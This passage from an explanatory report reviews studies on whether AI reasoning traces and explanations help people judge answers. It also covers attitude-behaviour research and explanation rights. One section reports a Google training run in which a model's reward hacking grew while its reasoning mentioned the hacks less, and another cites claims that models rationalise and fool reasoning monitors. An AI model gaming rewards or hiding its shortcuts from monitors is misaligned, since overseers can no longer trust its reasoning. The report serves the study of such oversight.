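For the full trace, recall was 76.0% and precision 57.9%, which gives 0.76 × 0.421 ÷ 0.579, or about 55%. The same calculation for each group gives:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points | 54% |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points | 60% |
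| Summary | 65% | 52% | 13 points | 56% |
| Justification | 75% | 58% | 17 points | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 60% |

Showing people the trace raised their acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only two. These figures don't fit well with Palod and colleagues' description of traces and justifications as "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept answers whether or not they are right. If the trace had been purely persuasive, acceptance of right and wrong answers should have risen by similar amounts, and the gap between them would have stayed near eight points.

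People who saw the trace separated right answers from wrong ones as well as those who saw arguments on both sides, the format that Palod and colleagues recommend. But the trace group accepted more answers, both right and wrong, so which format is better depends on how often the AI is right. If these acceptance rates stayed the same with an AI that was right in 80 of 100 cases, people would make about 70 correct judgements with the trace, 65 with arguments on both sides and 58 with the answer alone. If the AI were right in only 30, they would make about 57 correct judgements with arguments on both sides and 54 with the trace.

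Another problem with the claim that traces increased "false trust" is that false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues define it as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which was 47.3% for this group and 41.9% for people who saw the trace. They acknowledge the high figure for the answer-only group and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. But everyone had limited knowledge, so this doesn't explain why the groups with explanations had lower false trust.

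The evidence isn't strong enough to show that traces are informative either. Each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and Palod and colleagues give no significance tests with these results. A rough calculation, treating every judgement as independent, gives these effects of adding the trace:

- Acceptance of right answers rose by 15 points, give or take 13.
- Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 2 points, give or take 14.
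- The gap between them widened by 13 points, give or take 19.

The true margins are probably wider, because judgements by the same person tend to be similar. So the trace probably made people accept more right answers, but the study can't show whether it made them better at judging answers. The same is true of the arguments for and against, which widened the gap by the same amount. Palod and colleagues say that this format is the only one that "genuinely improves" people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their data don't support treating it differently from the trace.

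### Which explanations seemed to show how the model worked

After each judgement, Palod and colleagues asked whether the text had helped the participant understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the justifications, 72% of the arguments for and against, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces.

These ratings are close to the reverse of what the texts could show about R1's workings. R1 at least produced the trace on the way to its answer, while another model wrote the justification after only being told the answer and asked to defend it. But the justification was short and tidy, so users seem to rate how well an explanation shows a model's workings mostly by how easy it is to follow. If so, a company that chose explanations by these ratings would end up with polished justifications.

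People's ratings of individual traces were also a poor guide to whether they judged the answer correctly. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't, but their judgements were correct 56% and 67% of the time, respectively. With the arguments on both sides, people judged correctly more often when they found the text helpful (64%) than when they didn't (51%). The subgroups are small enough that both differences in accuracy could be due to chance. People also gave the ratings after deciding, so some may have called a trace helpful because they already believed its conclusion.

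### More acceptance of right advice, with little sign of better judgement

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues was larger and found a similar pattern. GPT-5.1's written explanations made participants more likely to accept right advice, with no measurable fall in how often they rejected wrong advice. There was no sign that the explanations improved their judgement.

There was no measurable fall in the rejection of wrong advice, but the reported margin of error is compatible with anything from a drop of about eight points to a rise of about four. Only a quarter of the advice was wrong, so there was much less data on how people handled wrong advice than on how they handled correct advice.

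Mishra and colleagues also tested another way of showing people the model's workings. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. Some participants saw only the assessment based on both, while others saw all three. Seeing all three raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7% but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%, and this time the fall was statistically significant.

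People became more willing to follow the advice when the assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed, but their decisions hardly changed when the two disagreed. Relying more on the advice when the assessments agree would normally be sensible, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time either way. Participants had no way of knowing this, but the result still shows that extra detail about how an AI system reached its conclusion can make its mistakes harder to reject.

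### Flawed reasoning about moral questions

Much of what people discuss with chatbots has no answer to check against. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines how people respond to bad reasoning in such cases. The researchers showed each of 800 online workers one picture with a description of a social situation, and an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

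Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then how far they agreed with the verdict, and finally whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. They answered the last two questions on seven-point scales.

| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
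| Contradiction | 69% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82), so differences in agreement account for about two thirds of the differences in trust. Park and colleagues take this to mean that people often trust a system because they agree with it, regardless of flaws in its reasoning.

The researchers decided which texts had flaws, so the lower ratings in the table must be due to the flaws. A contradiction or an invented detail lowered trust in the system by about a point. Readers who noticed a flaw trusted the system less, giving it an average rating of 1.99, compared with 3.12 from those who missed it.

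It is also fairly reasonable for readers to trust a moral adviser more when they agree with its verdict. When there is no answer key, a reader's own view of the case is some of the best evidence about whether the adviser will judge similar cases well. But someone who uses agreement as the test will rarely learn anything from the reasoning, and will accept a weak argument for what they already believe.

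Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice, and they seem to be the most common. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 examine explanations by six AI models, and it found missing steps in 56–68% of them. The researchers acknowledge that some of these steps may have been too obvious to need stating. If so, readers were right not to object.

A confident tone also made flaws harder to notice. Participants reported errors in 47% of texts with neutral wording and 41% of texts with phrases such as "without doubt". Their agreement and trust barely changed, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the effect.

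These rates probably overestimate how often people notice flaws in normal use, because the researchers asked everyone whether there was an error, and chatbot users aren't asked that. The experiment also didn't ask anyone to act on the verdict, so it measured stated trust and not reliance.

### How many people read the reasoning

Raw traces can be extremely long. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small reasoning model that produced an average of more than 15,000 tokens per maths question. Tokens are words and fragments of words, so this is roughly 11,000 words, or more than half an hour of reading for one answer.

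People find reasoning traces hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), 100 people each rated one of four kinds of reasoning for how well they understood it. R1's raw traces scored 3.46 on a five-point scale, while the three alternatives, which included summaries and explanations written afterwards, scored between 4.27 and 4.56. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that traces were long, repetitive and badly organised. They coped by reading selectively. Some checked the initial plan, some went to the key assumptions, and one looked for places where the model kept repeating itself.

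Several teams have tried to make traces easier to use:

- Felder and colleagues turned them into interactive diagrams with summaries that readers could expand. In a study with 18 people, the diagrams led to a more accurate understanding of the model's approach, with less effort than raw text.
- Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, displayed the reasoning as a tree that users could edit before the model answered. Their 16 participants reported more control and a better understanding of its assumptions.
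- Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the reasoning into self-contained steps that users could check and correct one at a time. People rated this as more useful and easier to use than ordinary step-by-step text.

These results show that good design can make a trace more pleasant and sometimes easier to understand. They give little evidence about whether readers then reject more wrong answers. In the study by Lim and colleagues, the format with a plan inspired the most confidence but made mistakes harder to spot than plain text did. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the openness of PaperTrail, the interface that linked a model's claims to evidence, may have made the system as a whole seem trustworthy. That would help explain why people kept relying on the model's text after their trust in the model itself had fallen.

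In nearly all of these experiments, the reasoning was already on the screen. There seem to be no published figures on how often users of everyday chatbots open a trace or summary, or how much of it they read. Researchers can't get these figures from conversation logs, which record what users type next but not what they looked at. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that such records also leave people's beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

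Limited evidence suggests that few people read a long trace in full. Felder and colleagues watched four experts use early versions of their diagrams, and all four began with an overview and opened details selectively. One said they would usually read the summaries and not click on the smaller boxes. Pang and colleagues report that people who tried an early version of the editable tree quickly lost patience when the reasoning was long. These were volunteers testing tools for reading traces, so ordinary users with a quick question are likely to read less.

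The share of people who read traces limits how much good or harm traces can do. In the exam experiment, people who saw the full trace judged about seven more answers in a hundred correctly than people who saw only the answer. If that gain were real and one chatbot user in ten opened the trace, traces would add less than one correct judgement per hundred across all users. The average gain could be somewhat higher if people mostly opened traces when they doubted the answer, because a trace is most likely to change their minds then.

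## Why words and choices come apart, and when they agree

Someone may ask for explanations in a survey and then not open them because they never wanted them much or were busy. They may also have preferred not to know what the explanations would reveal, or wanted them only in case something went wrong. These reasons are hard to tell apart from the studies described so far, partly because the studies compared different things.

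### What each study compared

| Case | What people said | What researchers observed | Same people? | Real stakes? | Which question it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI surveys and citizens' juries | How much they value explanations | No behaviour | – | No | None |
| Hypothetical payments | What they would pay | What people paid | Often not | Money | Adoption, by analogy |
| Berlin online shop | How much privacy worries them | Giving personal details | Yes | Their own data | Opening, by analogy |
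| Real loans | No comparable question | Opening an explanation | – | Loans and small bonuses | Opening |
| Self-driving car | How curious they were about one explanation | Opening it | Yes | No | Opening |
| Fact-checking | How far they trusted the AI | Following its advice | Yes | No, fixed pay | Reliance |
| Photographs of meals | Which explanation they preferred | Correct answers | Yes | No | Decision quality |
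| Mistakes planted in AI reasoning | Which format helped most | Finding the mistake | Yes | No | Decision quality |
| Exam answers | Whether the explanation helped | Correct judgements | Yes | 25 cents per answer | Decision quality |

No case combines a general question about AI explanations with a record of what the same people later did when something was at stake. The evidence on adoption is only indirect.

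People's answers predicted their behaviour best when they were asked about that specific behaviour, such as how curious they were about an explanation on the next screen. Their overall preferences among explanations were poor predictors of their accuracy. This makes sense because people know whether they feel curious but usually don't know how many mistakes they have missed.

### Approval without a price

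People may say explanations are important simply because they approve of them, as they might approve of protecting seabirds. If so, their answers should hardly change when a pollster offers twice as much explanation, and most of the demand for explanations should disappear once people have to give something up to get them.

The jurors' votes on kidney matching fit this account. But approval can't be the full explanation, because ratings depended on how serious the decision was, and some people give up money for an explanation, at least when it saves them work.

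### The effort of checking an answer

Rating an explanation "very important" takes a second, but reading one can take as long as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh this effort against the benefit of a correct answer, often unconsciously. People make this trade-off when choosing whether to do the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. By this reasoning, an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

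Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and checking catches every mistake. If a correct answer earns 50 cents, checking adds 10 cents on average, so it is worthwhile for anyone who would rather make the effort than lose 10 cents. If a correct answer earns one cent, checking adds a fifth of a cent, and few people should bother. A clearer explanation also makes checking more worthwhile, because it reduces the effort.

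This could explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit. For example, judging a meal from an AI's list of ingredients may take about as much thought as judging it from the photograph.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with 731 online workers, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

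| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze, and whether people saw the route | The route reduced overreliance in large mazes, with no clear effect in small or medium ones |
| 2 | 340, half from experiment 1 | Highlighted route or written directions ("left, up, right") | More overreliance with written directions |
| 3 | 286, all but 31 from earlier experiments | How obvious the AI's mistake was | No overreliance when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
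| 4 | 114 | 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer | Less overreliance with the larger reward |
| 5 | 76 | Pay for solving a maze with an explanation | People gave up more pay for clearer explanations, and for explanations of harder mazes |

Together, the experiments are evidence that effort and rewards affect whether people catch an AI's mistakes. The role of difficulty is less certain. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that the highlighted route would also help in medium mazes, but they found no clear effect there. The plausible range of effects in both the small and medium mazes included the benefit found in the large ones. So the route helped in large mazes, but the experiment doesn't firmly show that it helped more there than in smaller ones.

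The 0% result is also less impressive than it sounds. Only 15 people saw the blue route, and each received about three wrong suggestions. Even if all 45 decisions were independent, the true overreliance rate could be as high as about 6%. And an AI that could mark where its route crossed a wall could have avoided recommending that route.

The fifth experiment measured demand for explanations directly. People could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or 50 for solving it with an explanation as well. The researchers lowered the second offer each time someone took the explanation and raised it each time they refused, until they could estimate how much pay that person would give up for an explanation. People gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for written directions, or roughly two cents per maze.

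In medium mazes, people gave up pay for the highlighted route even though it hadn't measurably reduced overreliance there in the first experiment. They may have been paying to finish sooner rather than to avoid mistakes.

A highlighted route also contains everything someone needs to check the answer, unlike many real explanations, such as a list of the facts that most influenced a credit score. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to explanations that lack this information.

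The effort account predicts that people will open more explanations when reading them is quicker and when more depends on the decision. But Chan's loan officers were less likely to open an explanation when their pay depended on the loan.

### Avoiding unwelcome knowledge

Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, studied people who could avoid learning how their choices affected someone else. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, describes the game they used. (This is Kai Spiekermann, who was not involved in the Berlin shopping experiment.)

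Players chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the basic version, taking $6 left a stranger with $1, while taking $5 gave the stranger $5 too. About 74% of players took $5.

In another version, there was a 50% chance that the stranger's payments were swapped, which would make taking $6 better for both. Players could click a button to find out for free whether they were swapped. 44% didn't click, and 86% of those players took the $6. Among players who clicked and learned that taking the $6 would leave the stranger with less, only 25% took it.

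Someone who cared only about how the money was divided should have clicked, because the answer could change which option was fairer. Kuang and colleagues concluded that the preference for fairness was partly an illusion. Spiekermann suggests instead that some people think they have to make a sacrifice only when they know it will help. A loan officer might similarly feel obliged to act on discrimination they know about, but not to look for it.

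The result has held up well. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combined 14 studies that used the game and found that 45% of 3,332 participants avoided the information. The share ranged from 16% to 73% across studies. Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* describes a meta-analysis of such experiments in which 39% of people made the generous choice when they could avoid knowing its effects, compared with 55% when they had to know.

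But some of the people who didn't click may not have been paying attention. Grossman and Hua think inattention and limited memory could explain a sizable part of the ignorance. They report that ignorance fell sharply in one experiment when people had to choose whether to see the information, and fell further when the information appeared by default. However, it is hard to explain by inattention alone why people readily sought information that wasn't shown by default when not knowing no longer gave them an excuse to be selfish.

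If people avoid AI explanations for this reason, they should open more of them when the contents can't make them feel guilty. People in the loan experiment did so when arbitrary details replaced race and gender. Guilt doesn't explain the behavior of readers who have nothing to feel guilty about, such as the students setting rental prices.

### Misjudging when an explanation would help

People can also skip an explanation because they underestimate how useful it is. Chan's participants offered less for an explanation just after receiving information that made it more valuable.

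If misjudgement is the main problem, showing people a worked example should lead them to open explanations more often, especially when the explanation can change the decision. A general appeal to be careful should have less effect. If the main problem is the effort of reading, the example should make little difference, since the explanation still takes just as long to read.

People may also want explanations for reasons other than making better decisions. In the plan for the bidding experiment, Chan distinguished between practical usefulness, curiosity, and a sense of control. A person who mainly wants to feel in control might value having an explanation available more than reading it.

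### Explanations as insurance

Most people with home insurance make no claim in a given year, but they can still value the policy. Similarly, people can value having an explanation available even if they need it only after a bad decision.

Suppose a lender refuses 10% of applicants. For 20% of those, an explanation reveals a mistake they can correct, such as a debt they have already repaid, and the correction is worth £500. Before anyone knows the outcome, access to explanations is worth:

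10% × 20% × £500 = £10 per application

Explanations can be valuable even if few people open them. Across 100,000 applications, the lender would refuse 10,000 people, and 2,000 of them would gain a total of £1 million. Even if every refused applicant opened an explanation, 90% of applicants never would.

It doesn't prove high value either. If only half of the refused applicants opened their explanations, and they were no more likely than the others to find a mistake, the benefit would fall to £5 per application. It would also fall to £5 if an ordinary appeal would have corrected half of the mistakes anyway. If an explanation led to a correction in only one refusal in a thousand, access would be worth 5p. To estimate the value, a lender needs to count how many explanations lead to corrections as well as how many are opened.

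A lender that surveyed all its customers would hear mostly from people it had approved, who need an explanation least. They may also want a different kind of explanation than rejected applicants do. Ramon and colleagues found that people preferred a ranking of the most important factors to a counterfactual explanation only after an approval.

If people value explanations as insurance, they should open them mainly after bad outcomes and be unwilling to give up access beforehand. A lender could test this by offering applicants £5 off their fees to go without explanations. People who merely approve of explanations should take the money, while those who understand the £10 benefit should refuse it. The lender should also charge a second group £5 to add access, because people's choices in the gift card experiment depended heavily on what they already had.

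Explanations can also benefit people who never read them, because someone else can use them to inspect the system. If a regulator read 500 explanations and discovered that a lender was treating part-time workers unfairly, thousands of applicants could benefit. Researchers could find out how much people value this by asking them to choose between explanations that only they could read and explanations that only an inspector could read.

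### Matching the question to the act

Psychologists have long studied when attitudes predict behaviour. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, define both an attitude and an act by four elements. For an AI explanation, these might be:

- **Target:** the explanation beside a chatbot's answer
- **Action:** opening it
- **Context:** checking a household bill
- **Time:** the next four weeks

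After reviewing earlier research, Ajzen and Fishbein concluded that attitudes predict behaviour strongly only when the attitude and the behaviour concern at least the same target and the same action. Armitage and Christian give the example of predicting whether people go to church from their attitude to religion. This prediction can fail because a person can think well of religion without wanting to attend a service.

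A question about a specific behaviour can predict that behaviour better than a question about general attitudes. Macmillan's *Predicting Behavior* summarises a 1979 study of contraception in which women's use of the Pill was unrelated to their general attitudes towards birth control but correlated with their attitudes towards taking the Pill.

A general attitude can still predict a general pattern of behaviour. In *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*, researchers measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a town, then gave them opportunities to help the environment over eight months. The correlation between attitude and any single act averaged only 0.29, so the researchers combined the acts into a broader index. Combining acts helps because the chance reasons for doing or skipping each one tend to cancel out. For example,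 if ten acts each correlate at 0.29 with an attitude and at 0.2 with one another, their total will correlate at about 0.55 with the attitude.

A general wish for explainable AI might therefore predict how often someone opens explanations across many products, complains about unexplained decisions and chooses explainable systems, even if it hardly predicts whether they open any particular explanation.

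Even questions that closely match a behaviour predict it imperfectly. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports average correlations with later behaviour of 0.30 for attitudes and 0.42 for intentions, each based on more than 400 studies. Differences in intentions therefore account for about 18% of the differences in behaviour. The link is stronger when intentions are stable. In one study, the correlation was about 0.60 among people with more stable intentions and 0.27 among those with less stable ones.

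People's behaviour also correlates more strongly with whether they expect to enjoy something (0.30) than with whether they consider it beneficial (0.19). Surveys about AI usually ask whether explanations are important, but asking whether people find them interesting or tedious might reveal more about who will read them.

*Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005) combined 797 studies and found that attitudes predict behaviour less well when people feel social pressure or think the act is difficult. If a manager expects a decision every two minutes, a clerk's survey answers will poorly predict how many explanations the clerk opens.

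These correlations don't show that changing people's intentions would change what they do. *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) examined this with 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment strengthened people's intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and the behaviour by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, about 75% of treated people had stronger intentions than the average untreated person, but only about 64% did more of the behaviour.

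Some of that change probably didn't come from intentions. Conner and Norman note that behaviour still rose by 0.20 standard deviations in 15 other experiments where the treatments had barely affected intentions. A campaign that persuaded people to read AI explanations would therefore probably change their reading less than it changed their stated plans, and a more convenient button might increase reading without changing anyone's plans.

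### A poll question that could predict behaviour

A typical poll might ask, "How important is it to you that AI systems explain their decisions?" This question has a broad target and no action, context or time. A chatbot company that wanted to predict use could ask instead:

> "Over the next four weeks, when this chatbot answers a question about your household bills, how often will you open the explanation beside the answer?"

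People could respond on a seven-point scale from "never" to "every time". The company would then record how often each person opened an explanation beside such an answer during those four weeks.

Ajzen's *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire* recommends defining the behaviour before writing any questions and using the same definition throughout. The company could ask people whether opening these explanations would be pleasant or unpleasant, whether it would be easy, and how often they have opened one in the past four weeks. Past behaviour is a useful comparison because a survey adds little if last month's clicks predict next month's just as well.

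Asking people about their plans can also change what they do, so the company should leave some randomly chosen users out of the survey and compare how often the two groups open explanations.

This question is only about opening. The other uses of a survey need different questions and different evidence:

| What the researcher wants to predict | Question | Behaviour to record |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | "If the explanation uses a figure that isn't on your bill, how likely are you to reject the answer?" | Rejections of answers with such a mismatch |
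| Decision quality | "Which of these two formats makes a wrong figure easier to find?" | Wrong figures found with each format |
| Adoption | "Will you choose the plan with explanations next month if it costs £2 more?" | Plans bought at that price |
| Use after a bad outcome | "If we refuse your loan, how likely are you to open the explanation within a week?" | Openings by refused applicants within a week |

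The question about decision quality is the least certain to work, because people may misjudge which format helps them. Judging by the experiment with planted mistakes, it is still better than asking which format they like.

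## Whether survey demand should guide product design and alignment research

Even if a poll perfectly predicted how often people open explanations, it would not settle whether a company should offer them, because people sometimes want things that do them little good and rarely ask for protections they have never heard of. The same poll answers may also deserve more weight in some decisions than in others, since a chatbot company choosing a screen layout needs to know different things from a funder choosing which research to support.

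### Who appeals to public demand

Parker argues that "successful use of AI requires public license" and that governments may be unable to use AI effectively if they ignore how comfortable people are with it. Parker includes explainability among the conditions for public support, based on surveys of about 16,000 people and more detailed studies with another 400.

Nussberger and colleagues call public attitudes "critical for policy development at present". They also mention doctors who rejected AI systems because they couldn't see how the systems worked, and business executives who complained that "AI's inner workings are too opaque". The doctors' refusals are stronger evidence of demand than poll answers, because the doctors gave up whatever help the systems offered.

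Some software developers have also made an effort to see a model's reasoning. After Google removed detailed reasoning traces from AI Studio, its developer tool, a complaint thread called *Massive Regression* drew more than 100 comments. One person reported finding many ways to trick the model into revealing its raw reasoning.

Keswani and colleagues similarly use a survey to argue for new research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Most people they surveyed could imagine preferring an AI that reasons like a thoughtful human.

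These appeals rely on roughly the same argument:

1. People say they want to understand how AI systems reach their answers.
2. They would benefit from this, or would endorse the benefit if they thought about it.
3. The proposed feature or research would give them what they mean.
4. The same money and effort would not do more good elsewhere.

A poll is direct evidence only of what people say. The other three steps need separate evidence, and they can hold for a product feature but fail for a research programme.

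### What people say they want

People say they want explanations, but many also prefer accuracy when they have to choose. Anyone who bases decisions on polls has to accept both answers. Nussberger and colleagues worry that the public's preference for accuracy could encourage the spread of AI systems that make grave ethical decisions that are hard to explain. A company could cite the citizens' juries to defend an unexplained medical system, and a campaigner could just as easily cite the British surveys to oppose it.

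Polls may also miss the people who would gain the most from explanations. Parker points out that research often leaves out heavy users of public services, many of whom are vulnerable. A welfare claimant whose income depends on an automated assessment may want an explanation much more than the average respondent.

There is much less evidence of demand for alignment research. Keswani and colleagues asked people which systems they would prefer, not which research projects, and someone can want a certain kind of system without having a view on what research should produce it. A survey about research would have to describe several projects, say what each might achieve and cost, and ask people to divide a budget between them. Few people could do this well in a twenty-minute questionnaire. Members of a citizens' jury would have a better chance because they could question researchers for several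 days.

### Whether choices deserve more authority than words

Economists have often trusted what people choose more than what they say, because people can say they want something without giving anything up for it. The economist Amartya Sen criticised this habit in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), arguing that researchers exaggerate how hard it is to learn what people want by asking them and underestimate how hard it is to infer it from their behaviour.

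Sen later described a dinner guest who takes an apple when the basket holds two but leaves it when only one remains. The guest likes apples equally both times but thinks it rude to take the last one. Someone who saw only the second dinner might conclude that the guest doesn't like apples. Similarly, a nurse might leave an explanation closed in front of a patient because opening it could look like doubt.

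Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish the preferences that would make sense of a person's behaviour from the person's actual interests. They name five conditions that make the two more likely to differ, and all five can apply to AI explanations:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| People can choose by doing nothing | The explanation stays closed unless someone opens it |
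| The choice is complicated | A user can't easily tell what a chart of risk factors would add |
| People have little experience | Few people have challenged an automated refusal |
| Companies market the options | An advertisement praises a chatbot's visible "thinking" |
| Costs and benefits come at different times | Reading takes a minute now, but an unnoticed mistake costs money next year |

A low opening rate is therefore weak evidence that explanations are useless. But complexity and inexperience can distort survey answers too. Beshears and colleagues suggest giving more weight to choices people make actively and to choices they settle on after plenty of practice. A chatbot company could follow this advice by asking each user to turn explanations on or off, then asking again after three months of use.

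Behaviour can also exaggerate what people want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a person as having an impulsive side and a more considered one. The impulsive side may keep the person scrolling through posts that the considered side doesn't value. Even a company that cared only about its users' welfare could harm them by maximising the time they spend on its site. Similarly, a company that maximised how often people open explanations could end up with reasoning traces that are fun to watch but don't help anyone find mistakes.

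A study by Wiesenfeld and Nov raises the same problem for AI advice. According to the blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI*, people seeking health or financial advice wanted options and a recommendation from a human expert, but only the options from an AI system. Wiesenfeld and Nov note that many people nonetheless use AI agents that make decisions for them, and ask whether designers should follow people's stated or revealed preferences.

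The two facts may not conflict. The people who use agents may be different from those who wanted only options. Someone may also let an agent book a hotel but not choose a pension.

Survey answers should count for more when people can't show their preferences through their choices. Welfare claimants, unlike chatbot users, can't switch to another provider, so what they say is almost the only evidence of what they want. The same reasoning applies to alignment research, because nobody buys it for personal use and its benefits would go to everyone.

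Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue against treating preferences of any kind as the target for AI. They think an AI system should meet standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people affected. Accountants, for example, have to keep records even though most clients never ask to see them.

This fits legible AI reasoning well, because much of the benefit goes to people other than the user. It also leaves a role for public opinion, since experts setting the standards alone might choose ones the public would reject. Surveys can help show which standards people would accept, but they shouldn't be the only basis for the decision.

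### What people mean and what they would get

Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a phone bill may want to know whether the total is right. A written explanation would answer the request as worded, but a highlighted line on the bill would let them check the total. As in the fact-checking experiment, the most sceptical users may care more about checking the answer than about reading the AI's reasons.

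Developers may want the raw trace, even if a summary would suit a household customer. If a program fails because a model misread an instruction, the sentence that shows the mistake might appear only in the trace, and a summary could be useless to the developer.

The mismatch is greater in alignment research, where "understandable AI" can mean at least three kinds of work. Designers can write clearer explanations for users. Developers can train models in ways that keep their reasoning traces informative, so researchers can watch for bad behaviour. Interpretability researchers can study the calculations inside a model, which may reveal things that its written reasoning leaves out.

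Survey respondents who wanted decisions explained in non-technical terms might benefit far more from a tool that let researchers detect when a model was deceiving its users. But their answers are hardly evidence for building such a tool, which has to be justified by what it could detect.

### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Making a model's reasoning more pleasant to read could also make it less useful to researchers. A training accident at Google suggests how this might happen.

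During training, a program typically scores a model's work, and the model can sometimes find a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program might write one that recognises the test lists and returns the expected answers. Researchers call this "reward hacking".

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The run was small and wasn't part of any model that Google released. Over the course of training:

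- Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%.
- Terms related to hacking in its reasoning became 61% less frequent.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and the number also grew by 26%, to 126. Its reasoning would have included about 89 of the hacks at the start and 80 at the end, so the number left out would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the hacks included in the reasoning would think the problem had shrunk slightly, when it had grown by 26%.

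In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, though the size of the effect could be quite different in a larger model. Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Training a model to write reasoning that readers like could carry a similar risk. Whenever the reward depends on the text of the reasoning, training can change the text without changing how the model solves the problem. Reader ratings would discourage admissions of cheating less directly than Google's penalty did, but readers would probably rate "I can't solve this, so I'll guess and find a reason afterwards" lower than a tidy argument for the same guess. Over many rounds of training, the model might stop making such admissions.

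Google's run didn't test reader ratings, so this is an inference from how the training works. It is more worrying if models can easily control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is exceptionally good at this, and that nobody knew at its release because the test didn't yet exist.

In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that messy, jargon-filled reasoning can be a good sign. Schoen discusses evidence about models whose training rewards conflict with the values they are supposed to have. As the conflict grows, the models write more reasoning that rationalises their behaviour, and become better at fooling programs that monitor it. Users in a survey would almost certainly prefer tidy, plainly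 worded reasoning.

A company can avoid much of this conflict by training a separate model to summarise the trace and using readers' ratings only to improve the summaries. Researchers could still inspect the original trace.

The company would also need to check the summaries, since the ones users like most might leave out awkward details. It could collect traces that explicitly describe a shortcut the model took, and count how many of the summaries mention it. If changes that raised the average rating from 4.0 to 4.5 also cut that number from 80 in 100 to 50, the higher-rated summaries would be worse for anyone who needed to know about the shortcut.

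### The right to challenge a decision

Some reasons for making AI decisions understandable don't depend on how many people want explanations. For example, a person can't easily challenge a decision without knowing what it was based on.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-203/22.

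In February 2025, the court ruled that the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, entitles people in her position to an explanation that lets them "understand and challenge the automated decision", according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company that thinks the information includes a trade secret must tell an authority or court, which then weighs the competing rights (MLex, 2025).

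A passage of the judgment quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied". This wording seems to rule out a plausible story written afterwards, however much customers like it. Suppose a credit model rejected an applicant because of an outdated address, but a language model attributed the refusal to low income. She would waste time proving her income and never correct the address.

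Most people would not go to court over a contract worth €120 a year, but the ruling helps others who face similar automated decisions, including many who will never ask for an explanation.

### The AI Act's unsettled right to an explanation

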